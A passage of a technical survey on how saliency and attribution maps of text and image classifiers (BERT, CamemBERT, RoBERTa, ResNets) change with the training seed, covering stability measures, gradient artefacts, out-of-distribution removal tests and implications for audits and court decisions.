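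The removal test also supports the SHAP maps. Zafar and colleagues replaced words with a placeholder, starting with the highest-scored, until the network's label changed. On single review sentences, BERT's label changed after they replaced 22 per cent of the words in SHAP order, 50 per cent in input-gradient order and 61 per cent in random order. The "untrained" network's label changed after 26 per cent in SHAP order and 49 per cent in random order. SHAP found words that affected the label in both networks, even though the networks shared few of them. Like the covered photographs, these altered sentences are unusual inputs.

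### Maps of sentences instead of words

Two networks that rely on different words of praise may still agree on which sentences matter. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues tested this in *More Than Words* (2021) by using SHAP to remove and restore whole sentences instead of single words.

For BERT on film reviews, the two networks had exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53 per cent of the reviews, but never exactly the same top quarter of words. This is partly because an exact match is harder when the top quarter contains more items. In a review of 12 sentences and 240 words, the top quarter is three sentences or 60 words, and one different word prevents an exact match.

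The median overlap is a fairer comparison. For film reviews and medical abstracts, it was 5 to 22 points higher on a 100-point scale for sentences than for words with all four encoders. For Wikipedia articles, which the networks classified as promotional or neutral, it was 4 to 25 points lower for sentences. The researchers don't explain the reversal. A promotional tone may run through an entire article, so many sentences would carry similar evidence and a small change in the scores could reorder them.

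Sentence maps also separated trained from "untrained" networks better than word maps did. The two kinds of network had no top sentences in common in 49 per cent of the film reviews, but no top words in common in only 8 per cent. With Integrated Gradients, sentence maps usually agreed better between seeds but were worse at telling trained and "untrained" networks apart.

The researchers also ran SHAP ten times on the same network. For BERT on film reviews, the overlap between runs was higher for sentences than for words by a median of 62 points. Since overlap cannot exceed 100, two SHAP runs on one network had a word overlap of 38 or less for at least half of the reviews. Yet the earlier study found a mean overlap of 68 between two different networks with the same encoder and task. This would be possible if the earlier study used the same random subsets of words for both networks, so that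 they shared some of the sampling noise. For long texts, the word overlap between SHAP maps may depend as much on the sampling as on the seed.

More stable maps were only slightly more useful to readers. People labelled film reviews correctly 87 per cent of the time without highlights, 84 per cent with highlighted sentences and 80 per cent with highlighted words. On Wikipedia articles, the figures were 62, 65 and 61 per cent. The differences between sentence and word highlights were not statistically significant on either dataset after correction.

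### Changing the pretraining seed as well

These networks all started from the same encoder. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) instead used ten BERT models from the MultiBERTs collection, each pretrained from different starting weights. They fine-tuned all ten on the same review sentences, then compared the saliency maps of every pair by the overlap of their top quarter of words and the rank correlation of the complete maps.

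ALTI, the paper's own attribution method, produced more similar maps across the ten networks than gradient methods did. In each attention layer, the output vector for a word is a sum of vectors, one from each word in the text. ALTI gives more credit to vectors that lie closer to the sum. Suppose the output is (4, 2) and two words contribute (3, 2) and (1, 0). Their distances from the output, found by adding up the differences in each coordinate, are 1 and 5. ALTI subtracts each distance from the output's length, which is 6 by the same measure. This leaves 5 and 1, so the first word gets five sixths of the credit. Each layer yields a table of these credits, and multiplying the tables for all layers together gives each input word's share of the final representation.

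Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI ignores the classifier on top of the encoder. Two networks with the same encoder would therefore have the same ALTI map even if their classifiers were completely different, which removes a source of variation that affects other methods. ALTI's stability did not make it worse at finding words that matter in the researchers' removal tests. On the review sentences, removing ALTI's top words lowered BERT's probability for the predicted class by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.20 for input gradients and 0.22 for Integrated Gradients.

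Attention also seems to change little when the encoder stays the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) includes a preliminary test on ten sentences that scores each word by the average attention it receives across all heads and layers. Fine-tuning with five seeds made the ranking of neighbouring words unstable in 14.5 per cent of pairs. Adding random noise to the weights made 88 per cent unstable, so noise is a poor substitute for retraining. The average includes all the pretrained layers, which a brief fine-tuning run may barely alter.

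### Two hundred networks for French news

Researchers found far less agreement when they compared complete maps from many fine-tuning runs. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 articles from the website of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, half of them news and half opinion. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French encoder with 110 million weights, 200 times, changing only the seed. They made the maps with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for attention-based networks.

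Accuracy on the 1,000 test articles ranged from 93.1 to 96.6 per cent. The researchers wanted a group of networks that nobody could rank by accuracy, so they kept the 100 most accurate, which scored between 95.4 and 96.6 per cent. Their test compares the highest accuracy a with the lowest b:

$$z = \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}}, \qquad \bar p = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

With a = 0.966, b = 0.954 and n = 1,000, z is 1.94, just below the significance threshold of 1.96. The networks in the group are equivalent only relative to this test set. A larger test set would reveal smaller differences, so the researchers would need to train more networks to find 100 that passed.

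They then chose two short news texts, 49 and 51 words long counting punctuation marks, and the networks agreed on the label for each. They split the maps of each text into two halves at random, joined the maps in each half end to end, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two lists. Each position in the lists pairs two networks' saliency values for the same word, so the result is roughly the correlation between two networks' maps. They repeated this 10,000 times with new splits.

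| Networks | Correlation, first text | Correlation, second text |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 100 most accurate | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 100 closest in accuracy | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 50 most accurate | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Selecting networks by accuracy barely changed the correlations, so weaker networks do not explain the disagreement. The choice of text affected the correlations more, but two texts are too few to estimate how similar the maps are for a typical article.

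For a third article, about a motion in parliament, two networks highlighted punctuation, quotation marks and conjunctions, while another highlighted political actors such as the parties, the government and the European Union. All three networks correctly labelled the article as news. An editor might conclude from the first two maps that the classifier recognises a reporting style, and from the other that it recognises political subject matter.

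For comparison, Bogaert and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the proportions of adjectives, numbers and first-person pronouns. Its training always reaches the same solution, so every article has a fixed map. The model's accuracy was 88.9 per cent on the RTBF articles and 76.8 per cent on articles from the newspaper *Le Soir*, where the best CamemBERT network reached 90.5. The fixed map is also incomplete because two of the features, average word length and vocabulary variety, describe the whole article and cannot be assigned to particular words.

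The unstable maps still contained useful information. The researchers averaged the relevance of each word over 1,000 articles for ten CamemBERT networks and kept words that ranked in the top 100 for at least five of them. The news list was full of weekdays and verbs such as "indicated" and "specified", and the opinion list included "disaster", "imagine" and "in short". The researchers used these lists to design nine new features for the logistic regression. Accuracy on the RTBF articles rose only to 89.6 per cent, not a significant improvement, but on *Le Soir* it rose from 76.8 to 80.6 per cent. Averaging over many articles and networks can therefore reveal patterns that hold in a different newspaper, even though a single map of one article is a poor guide to what another network would use.

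### Correlation with the mean map

Comparing every pair among 100 networks takes 4,950 correlations per text. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert propose comparing each network's map with the mean map of other networks instead. They leave the network's own map out of the mean because including it would raise the correlation even if the maps had nothing in common.

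They had previously used a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the variance of the mean map across words by the average variance of each word's score across networks. This ratio can miss a large difference, as this example with two pairs of networks and a four-word text shows.

| | Map of one network | Map of the other network | Mean map | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
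| Pair 1 | (3, 5, 3, 5) | (1, 3, 1, 3) | (2, 4, 2, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| Pair 2 | (3, 5, 1, 3) | (1, 3, 3, 5) | (2, 4, 2, 4) | 1 | 0 |

In pair 1, both networks rank the second and fourth words highest, whereas in pair 2 the networks give different words the highest score. The signal-to-noise ratio is the same for both pairs because each word's score lies 1 above or below that word's mean. The correlation distinguishes the pairs but doesn't reflect that one network in pair 1 scores every word 2 points higher than the other. Bogaert and colleagues therefore recommend the correlation for comparing many texts or settings, and plots of each word's scores for studying a single text.

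Correlation with a mean map is higher than correlation between two individual maps, because averaging removes noise from one side of the comparison. If two networks' maps have a typical correlation of ρ, the expected correlation between one map and the mean of k others is about

$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

For large k, this approaches √ρ. With 99 other networks, the correlations of 0.15 and 0.39 for the French texts would become about 0.38 and 0.62.

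Using the new measure, Bogaert and colleagues compared training all of CamemBERT's weights on the French articles with freezing the encoder and training only the final layers. Freezing the encoder made the maps much more stable. For a text of 51 words, the researchers kept the seven highest-scored words from each map. Across 100 seeds, these included only ten different words for the networks with frozen encoders, but most of the text for the fully trained networks.

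The number of layers that could change during training may explain much of the gap between the English and French results. Zafar and colleagues changed at most the last two layers of the encoder, and their networks shared about four fifths of their top words. In the French study, all the layers could change. The studies also used different attribution methods and measures, so a direct test would have to use the same method and measure for both kinds of training.

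### When one word decides the label

The French articles contain many possible clues, and nobody knows which ones a good classifier should use. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) built a task where the right clue is known. They wrote 10,000 ten-word sentences in two classes. The only difference between the classes was that every sentence in one contained the name "John" and every sentence in the other contained "James".

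Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa 200 times and kept 100 networks of equivalent accuracy, all of which labelled every test sentence correctly. For 80 sentences, they measured the correlation of each network's map with the mean map of the other 99. The correlations were close to 1, and the maps gave high relevance only to the name in each sentence. Retraining therefore does not necessarily change a saliency map much, even when all the weights of a large encoder can change.

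The agreement is slightly more surprising than it looks, because a network could label every sentence correctly by checking only for "John" and assigning every other sentence to the other class. Some seeds might have led to that rule and others to one that checks only for "James". The stable maps for both classes suggest that nearly all the networks learned to recognise both names.

Loncour and colleagues then shuffled the words in every sentence and trained new networks on the shuffled text. The maps were slightly less stable in all but one comparison, although the name still determined the label. The researchers suspect that the networks learn weak, task-irrelevant relations between words, and that the attribution method includes these relations in the maps.

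Stability fell further when they replaced "James" with random words, so that only the presence or absence of "John" separated the classes. The networks could still label every sentence correctly, but a saliency map can only score words that are present, and in a sentence without "John" none of those words is evidence for the label. The mean-map correlation for sentences without "John" was about 0.7, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two individual maps.

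The correlation of 0.7 cannot come from shared evidence in these sentences, because there is none. Loncour and colleagues found that average relevance was highest at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. The networks share a pretrained encoder, which may favour the same positions after every fine-tuning run. A comparison with a network whose final layers are random, as in the English study, would show how much of the 0.7 comes from the encoder.

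### Preferences for positions and punctuation

Such preferences can also vary with the seed. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) fine-tuned BERT and a newer encoder, ModernBERT, with ten seeds each on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only commas and full stops. Since there was nothing to learn, the networks performed at about chance level, and an unbiased map would be equally likely to give its highest score to any position.

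For each network and each of six attribution methods, the researchers counted how often the top-scored token fell at each position across 1,000 test sequences. They compared networks using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence and also runs from 0 to 1. For example, if one network picks each of three positions equally often and another picks the last position half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, the distance between them is 0.14.

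The average distance between seeds was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT for positions, and 0.19 and 0.23 for token types, such as comma or full stop. These distances were larger than chance variation in random maps would produce in every combination of encoder, method and dataset, so the networks had acquired different preferences even though no position or token predicted the label. Input gradients had the strongest position preferences in most settings, and for ModernBERT on the commas and full stops they mainly favoured the start of the sequence.

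Seeds mattered less when the text contained real evidence. Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences that each described a cause and its effect, or three that did not, and trained networks to tell the two kinds of text apart. Every group appeared in all six possible orders, so no position was more informative than another. The networks' F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, were above 0.98. The distance between seeds in how often each sentence position contained the top-scored word was only 0.03 to 0.15. LIME was the most consistent method, and for BERT it mostly highlighted causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken".

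The measure, like separability, compares whole collections of maps, so these low distances do not show that the networks highlighted the same sentence in each text. Small distances are also more likely with only three positions, as Kamp and colleagues note.

In texts without a causal statement, the methods more often highlighted function words and punctuation, much as relevance spread to uninformative words in the sentences without "John". BERT's maps also favoured the last sentence, especially in these texts. A highlighted comma in such a text is weak evidence that the comma caused the label.

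### Two real classification tasks

For most real classes, the evidence in a text lies somewhere between a single decisive word and nothing at all. Loncour and colleagues compared the French news task with sorting abstracts of English research papers into astrophysics and number theory. They again used 100 networks per task and only texts that all the networks labelled alike. The networks correctly classified 99.8 per cent of the abstracts and about 96 per cent of the news articles.

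The task affected stability more than word order or the type of class did. Loncour and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to vocabulary. Words such as "galaxy" or "prime" would almost be enough to identify a paper's field, whereas telling news from opinion may depend on how words relate to one another. This explanation would fit the single-name experiment, but the tasks also differ in language, encoder and text length. The articles average 339 tokens and the abstracts 148. A longer text has more passages that could each be enough to classify it, so two networks may rely on different ones.

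The stability of the saliency maps also differed between the news and opinion classes. The researchers see this as the same effect as in the "John" task, where one class lacked a marker. But the earlier French study found typical words for both classes, including weekdays and reporting verbs for news, so neither class is defined simply by lacking a marker. Removing those words from the articles and retraining the networks would test whether the maps of news articles become less stable.

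## Whether the difference lies in the network or in the map

Whether divergent maps are a problem depends on what a saliency map is supposed to show. Such maps are usually described as identifying the features important to a decision. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that people who hear this description expect a map to show what the network learned to count for and against the decision. Under this expectation, the map should depend on the training data but not on the random seed.

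Audits of image classifiers depend on the same expectation. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues published an audit of what they called Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, cite it as evidence that networks can learn to rely on source tags and artificial padding in images. They also mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appear in photographs when dermatologists already suspect cancer.

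A source tag highlighted in one network's saliency maps is evidence that the network uses the tag, but weaker evidence that a network retrained with a different seed does. If one training run in five produces a network that uses the tag, an audit of a single network will miss the problem four times out of five. Retraining a network after it passes the audit carries the same one-in-five risk.

Several conclusions are possible when saliency maps diverge, and more than one can be true of the same pair. The networks may use different evidence, in which case auditors have to repeat the audit after each retraining. The maps may contain artefacts, which would make even the first audit unreliable. Each map may describe its own network correctly and still be poor evidence about the data. The difference may also be harmless, because both networks use good evidence to reach the same answer.

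### Faithful maps of different networks

Watson and colleagues conclude that the networks differ and that the maps correctly reflect this. They found low consistency both with SHAP, which perturbs the input, and with Integrated Gradients, which uses derivatives, so a flaw peculiar to one method cannot explain both results. They also measured what they call explanation accuracy by training a network of the same architecture on the maps instead of the original images and checking how well it could classify them. Their conclusion depends on the maps being faithful, in which case the inconsistency must come from the networks or from the way they learn.

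High explanation accuracy does not establish that a saliency map shows what the network used. A map that only traced the outline of a digit would let a second network recognise the digit even if the first network had not used the outline.

Better support comes from tasks in which researchers control the evidence. When a single name determined each sentence's label, the maps of 100 networks agreed almost perfectly. Loncour and colleagues used the same attribution method and training settings for French news articles, which contain many clues, and found much less agreement. If flaws in the method caused most of the variation, the maps should have varied more on the simple task. Redundant evidence explains the contrast well, but the sentences in the simple task had only ten words, and a flaw in the method might grow with text length.

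### Gradients that change while every prediction stays the same

Some differences between maps have nothing to do with the evidence a network uses. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the softmax function, which turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If every logit rises by the same amount g(x), the factor e^g(x) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function.

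Suppose network C has logits 2x₁ and 0 for two classes, and network D has logits 2x₁ + 3x₂ and 3x₂. The logits differ by 2x₁ in both networks, so C and D give every input the same probabilities. The gradient of the first class's logit is (2, 0) for C and (2, 3) for D, so D's map ranks x₂ first even though x₂ never affects a prediction. Input gradients still satisfy implementation invariance because the two networks have different logits, but anyone who uses only the probabilities would regard C and D as the same network.

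Ordinary training can leave such a shared part behind. In the final layer, each class i has a weight vector w_i, and its logit is w_i·h(x) plus a constant, where h(x) is the output of the layer before. The derivative of the usual loss with respect to w_i is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h(x)$$

where y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities sum to 1 and so do the y_i, so these derivatives sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of the weight vectors, and that average keeps its random starting value. It adds the same amount to every logit and so affects the gradient map of every class, but no prediction.

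This bears on the experiments with 30 image classifiers, because Woerl and colleagues differentiated logits. They trained most of their networks with Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, so the average could drift, and nothing in the loss pulls it towards a particular value. The effect is probably small with ten classes, because the average of ten random vectors is about a third as long as one of them, and training adds to the individual vectors without adding to the average. The effect may still account for some of the noise that Woerl and colleagues found in linear models, which they attributed to imperfect optimisation.

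Subtracting the mean of all the logits before taking the gradient removes the part they share. For both C and D, the first logit minus the mean is x₁, and both maps become (1, 0). Repeating the 30-network comparison with centred logits would show how much of the measured noise comes from the shared part. The gradient of the loss also removes this part, but it is close to zero when the network is confident, and Srinivas and Fleuret point out that small random differences can then dominate it.

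Srinivas and Fleuret also question what a logit gradient measures. A classifier's logits can also be read as an unnormalised model of the images themselves, in which a high logit for "dog" means the image is a typical dog picture. On this interpretation, the gradient shows how to make the image more typical of its class, which may differ from what separates dogs from cats. Two networks could then separate the classes in the same way and still have different maps, because the loss does not train them to model typical images.

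### Inputs outside the training data

SHAP, LIME and the removal tests that researchers use to check saliency maps all depend on a network's output for altered inputs. Hase and colleagues argue that this makes the map depend on the random seed. Their example is a BERT network trained on a sentiment dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. To score a word, an attribution method replaces it with a placeholder token and measures how far the output falls. The placeholder never occurs in the training data, so the data don't determine the network's output for it.

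Suppose two such networks both give "excellent" a 0.98 probability of being positive. When the placeholder replaces the word, one network outputs 0.50 and the other 0.95. The word's score is therefore 0.48 in the first network and 0.03 in the second, although both learned the same thing about "excellent". The starting weights and other training choices produced the difference.

Earlier researchers had objected that a removal test cannot show whether the output changed because information was lost or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues find this objection too weak, because for any one trained network, replacing the words is what changed the output. A network trained on inputs with missing words might have reacted differently, but it would be a different network. They object instead that the map depends on how the network responds to altered inputs, which the training data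 did not determine, while readers take the map to show what the network learned. The difference between two such maps therefore reflects a real difference in how the networks behave on altered inputs, but it is misleading about the evidence they use on ordinary ones.

Hase and colleagues propose to train the network on altered inputs as well. Each text in a batch appears twice under the same label, once in full and once with only 5 to 50 per cent of its tokens, chosen at random. Across six datasets this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

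Training on partial texts also affected removal tests. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, removing the words that a search had picked as most important lowered confidence by an average of 73 points in ordinary networks and 48 points in networks trained on partial texts. Part of the larger drop may therefore be due to the altered text being unfamiliar to ordinary networks. But networks trained on partial texts may also have learned to use more of the redundant evidence, so that losing those words lowered their confidence less.

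Hase and colleagues trained ten networks per setting with different seeds and used them to estimate the uncertainty of their scores. Comparing the ten networks' maps with and without the extra training would test their argument directly. Even if the extra training made the maps more alike, it would not help an auditor with a network already in use, because it produces a new network.

Artefacts can also make maps agree. Adebayo and colleagues warn that people cannot reliably distinguish networks with similar structure but very different weights by looking at their maps. An attribution method can therefore exaggerate or hide the difference between two networks.

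### What one network can show about a disease

Woerl and colleagues accept that a map may describe its network correctly, but they are concerned with researchers who want to use the map to learn about a disease. They divide the influences on a saliency map into intrinsic ones, which belong to the phenomenon, and extrinsic ones, such as the architecture, the training procedure and the starting weights. A tumour does not depend on the seed, so any part of the map that changes with the seed is extrinsic. They write that the maps need not be wrong but "must be at least incomplete at times".

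They draw on earlier work on scientific inference from trained models, including a 2022 paper by Freiesleben and colleagues, and treat the trained network as a random draw, so one network is a sample of size one. If a fraction q of training runs use a certain tissue feature, the chance that none of n networks uses it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one network that uses the feature, five networks are enough if half of all runs use it, but 29 are needed if only one run in ten does.

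Averaging the maps can hide a feature that only a few networks use. If three of 30 networks use it, it appears in the average map at about a tenth of its strength in those three. The average can show what most networks rely on, but a researcher looking for every informative feature should also examine the individual maps.

Martins (2021), in *Interpretability of deep neural networks at the model level*, compares how much saliency maps vary between networks for the same image with how much they vary between images for the same network. Martins trained 200 networks for tasks such as recognising glasses or facial hair on cartoon faces, and examined gradient maps and occlusion maps, which show how the output changes when a small square covers part of the image. If the map of a face changes more with the seed than with the face, it is poor evidence about the face. In some settings, the comparison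 revealed possible problems with the features that the maps highlight.

More seeds cannot remove extrinsic influences that all the networks share, such as their architecture or one hospital's way of staining its tissue slides.

### Different evidence for the same answer

Perhaps the maps of two networks should not have to match. Arun and colleagues state that nothing requires the interpretations of two models to be the same. Bogaert and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection to implementation invariance, that two different methods can reach the same solution. Two doctors may correctly diagnose the same illness, one from a blood test and the other from a scan, and this difference would not make either diagnosis unreliable.

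Chest X-rays are an example. Arun and colleagues note that a chest tube in an X-ray implies a pneumothorax, because doctors insert the tube to treat it. One network might rely on the edge of the collapsed lung and another on the tube, and both would do well on the test images. Reliance on the tube could also help explain why the maps matched the radiologists' markings poorly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best attribution method scored 0.224 for locating a pneumothorax, against 0.404 for a network trained to mark it. Much of the tube may lie outside the marked area, so a map that correctly highlighted the tube would score lower.

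The example also limits the argument, because the tube is good evidence in the test images but useless for untreated patients. A hospital that wants to find new cases therefore needs the network that looks at the lung. Different evidence is harmless only if both kinds remain reliable where people use the network. Equal test accuracy does not show that they will, and the stress tests on pixelated photographs give some reason to doubt it for networks that differ only in seed.

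Bogaert and colleagues also argue that if two fixed procedures reach the same answer in different ways, explaining the one in use may be enough. With retrained networks, however, the random seed determines how a network reaches its answer. They therefore ask for the distribution of maps over many seeds, and want it to differ clearly from a uniform one. Suppose someone maps a 50-word text with 100 networks and counts how often each word scores highest. If one word comes first in 60 of them, training has found something that most runs share. If each word comes first about twice, the top word in any single map is arbitrary.

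They limit this claim to the combination of network, attribution method and task they used, and do not say that variation makes the maps less convincing to readers. The variation does complicate the explanation, since a distribution of scores for each word is harder to take in than one highlighted passage.

### Why infidelity scores and layer comparisons do not settle it

Infidelity seems a natural way to tell faithful maps from artefacts. For a map m, a network F and a change δ to the input, it is the average of the squared prediction error

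$$\big(\delta\cdot m - [F(x) - F(x-\delta)]\big)^2$$

Infidelity depends on the scale of the network's output. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves every predicted label unchanged, but it makes the gradient map 10 times larger and the infidelity 100 times higher. Watson and colleagues compared infidelity across different architectures and two datasets, so some of the variation they saw may reflect differences in output scale.

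*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* reports that the average infidelity of Integrated Gradients on the Inception network fell from 2.84 with the trained weights to 0.06 after the researchers randomised the last layer. A lower score counts as better, but the network could no longer classify anything. Randomising the next block of layers as well raised the score to 1,234, and randomising the block after that raised it to 12.7 million. For BERT, it stayed close to zero at every stage. The researchers link the score to the smoothness of the network's function, and found that replacing ReLU units with smoother ones lowered it.

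A good infidelity score therefore means that the map predicts small changes in its own network's output, whatever that network has learned. The score doesn't detect the shared part of the logits either. Networks C and D are linear, so their gradient maps predict every change in their logits exactly and both have an infidelity of zero, even though D's map gives the highest rank to an input that affects no prediction.

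Comparisons of internal layers, such as the SVCCA analysis of the digit networks, have a different weakness, which is that networks with similar layers can produce different maps. Suppose two networks each have a hidden layer with one unit that copies the first pixel and one that copies the second. The first network combines these units with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the second with 0.2 and 0.8. SVCCA would give the identical hidden layers a perfect score, but the two networks' maps rank the pixels in opposite orders. Text classifiers built on the same frozen encoder are a real example, since only their final layers can differ.

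Two networks can also have identical maps even though their layers differ, as with the networks of eight ReLU neurons that stored one feature differently but computed the same function. Comparing layers helps show where two networks diverge during training, but a difference between layers can explain a difference between maps only if it affects the output.

### Removing one network's evidence from another

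A cross-deletion test could separate these possibilities more directly. For two networks that agree on an input's label, the test removes the parts of the input that the first network's map ranks highest and measures how much each network's score for that label drops. It then does the same with the second network's map. If the maps reflect real differences in the evidence the networks use, removing each map's top-ranked parts should lower its own network's score more than the other's.

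The table shows the results for two pairs of simple networks when both pixels start at 1. Networks A and B are the linear models with two matching pixels, and their weights are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), respectively. The drops are in the output for A and B, and in the probability of the first class for C and D.

| Pixel removed | Drop in A | Drop in B | Drop in C | Drop in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
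| First pixel, ranked highest by the maps of A and C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Second pixel, ranked highest by the maps of B and D | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The maps of A and B both pass, because each identifies the pixel that matters most to its own network. The drops are the same for C and D, so the difference between their maps does not reflect any difference in their predictions. D's map fails the test. But if the test used logits, removing the second pixel would lower D's first logit by 3 and leave C's unchanged, and the artefact would look like a real difference between the networks. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that removal tests measure probabilities or accuracy.

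They also ran a version of this test with networks that differed in their training objective instead of their seed. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way and three more, each with a different added penalty. One penalty kept the input gradients small, another made the logits a better model of the images, and the third made them a worse one. They used each network's gradient maps to choose the least important pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's mean value, and measured the ordinary network's accuracy. Its accuracy remained higher with maps from the first two penalised networks than with its own.

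If a network's own gradient map were the best guide to what it uses, another network's map should not be a better one. The result suggests that gradient maps are noisy measurements of evidence that the networks largely share. It does not show how far this applies to networks that differ only in their random seed, since the networks with better maps were trained on different objectives. A test with retrained networks would favour the view that the differences between maps are artefacts if the average map of the other networks predicted a network's behaviour better than its own map did.

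Carter and colleagues compared copies of the same architecture with different starting weights, but they kept the important pixels instead of removing them. They masked pixels one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss least reduced the network's confidence, until only 5 per cent were left, or about 51 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet18 used to choose the pixels classified 94.8 per cent of the test images correctly from them alone. A second ResNet18 managed only 25.8 per cent with the same pixels, and two networks of other architectures reached 29.2 and 27.5 per cent. With 5 per cent of pixels chosen at random, ResNet18 networks scored about 10 per cent, the same as guessing.

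The pixels that were sufficient for one network were therefore mostly insufficient for its copy. Carter and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 does not determine which of many statistical patterns a network uses. They found that ensembles need more pixels than their individual members to reach the same confidence, which fits the idea that each member relies on different evidence.

However, an image with 95 per cent of its pixels masked is very unlike anything in the training data. The selection procedure searches for a pattern that keeps one network confident on such an image, and Hase and colleagues' argument suggests that this pattern depends heavily on the seed. Two networks could use the same evidence in ordinary photographs and still react differently to 51 scattered pixels. Carter and colleagues also found their pixels by a search rather than from a saliency map, so their result does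 not show whether the usual attribution methods would identify different pixels.

One reply to the concern about strange inputs is that the selected pixels carry real information. New ResNet18 networks trained only on such pixels reached 94.96 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.17 per cent for networks trained on full images. People shown these pixels scored only 19.2 per cent on average. But the first network's prediction guided the selection, so the positions of the pixels may themselves reveal the label. Training a network on the positions alone, with the colours removed, would show how much they reveal.

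A full test would use perhaps ten networks that differ only in seed and apply every network's map to all ten. The drops form a 10-by-10 table, with each network's response to its own map on the diagonal. If the diagonal drops are clearly larger than the rest, the maps contain information about individual networks. If all the drops are similar and larger than those from random removal, the networks share the evidence and the maps differ for other reasons. If the drops are no larger than those from random removal, either the maps are uninformative or the evidence is redundant.

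Because an image can contain redundant evidence, researchers should also test the network on only the highest-ranked parts, as Carter and colleagues did with their pixels. If the network still labels the image a car when only the headlights remain, the headlights are sufficient for that label, even if removing them changes little. Researchers would then have to repeat the test on networks trained with partial inputs, to see whether the result depends on how networks react to unfamiliar images.

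### A refused litigant

Bogaert and colleagues mention law as a field where the decisions of opaque models have important consequences. Suppose a court sorts applications with a text classifier, which recommends refusing one litigant's request. The saliency map highlights a sentence about a missed deadline. By the time the litigant appeals, the court has retrained the classifier with a new seed. The classifier recommends refusal again, but the new map highlights a sentence about missing documents.

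If each map is faithful to its own network, the litigant had reason to contest the deadline the first time and the documents the second time. Winning the first argument would not help with the second network. If the maps contain artefacts, the litigant may have based the appeal on a sentence that never affected the recommendation. The court can check this for the network it used by removing the sentence and running the classifier again, though the shortened application may be unlike any in the training data.

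The difference could also be harmless. Both sentences may give valid grounds for refusal, in which case the second strengthens the refusal. The litigant still needs to know both, because answering only one would leave the outcome unchanged. Even together, the two maps would not show that missed deadlines usually lead to refusal in this court. To establish that, a lawyer would need maps from many retrained networks and, better still, the court's past decisions.

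Bogaert and colleagues' condition matters most if the court defends its recommendation by pointing to the map. Suppose the court retrains the classifier 100 times and all 100 networks recommend refusal. If 80 of them highlight the deadline, the court can say that its records point to the deadline, at least as this kind of network learns from them. If the highlighted sentences are spread evenly across the application, the recommendation is stable, but the reason in the litigant's letter was a matter of chance.
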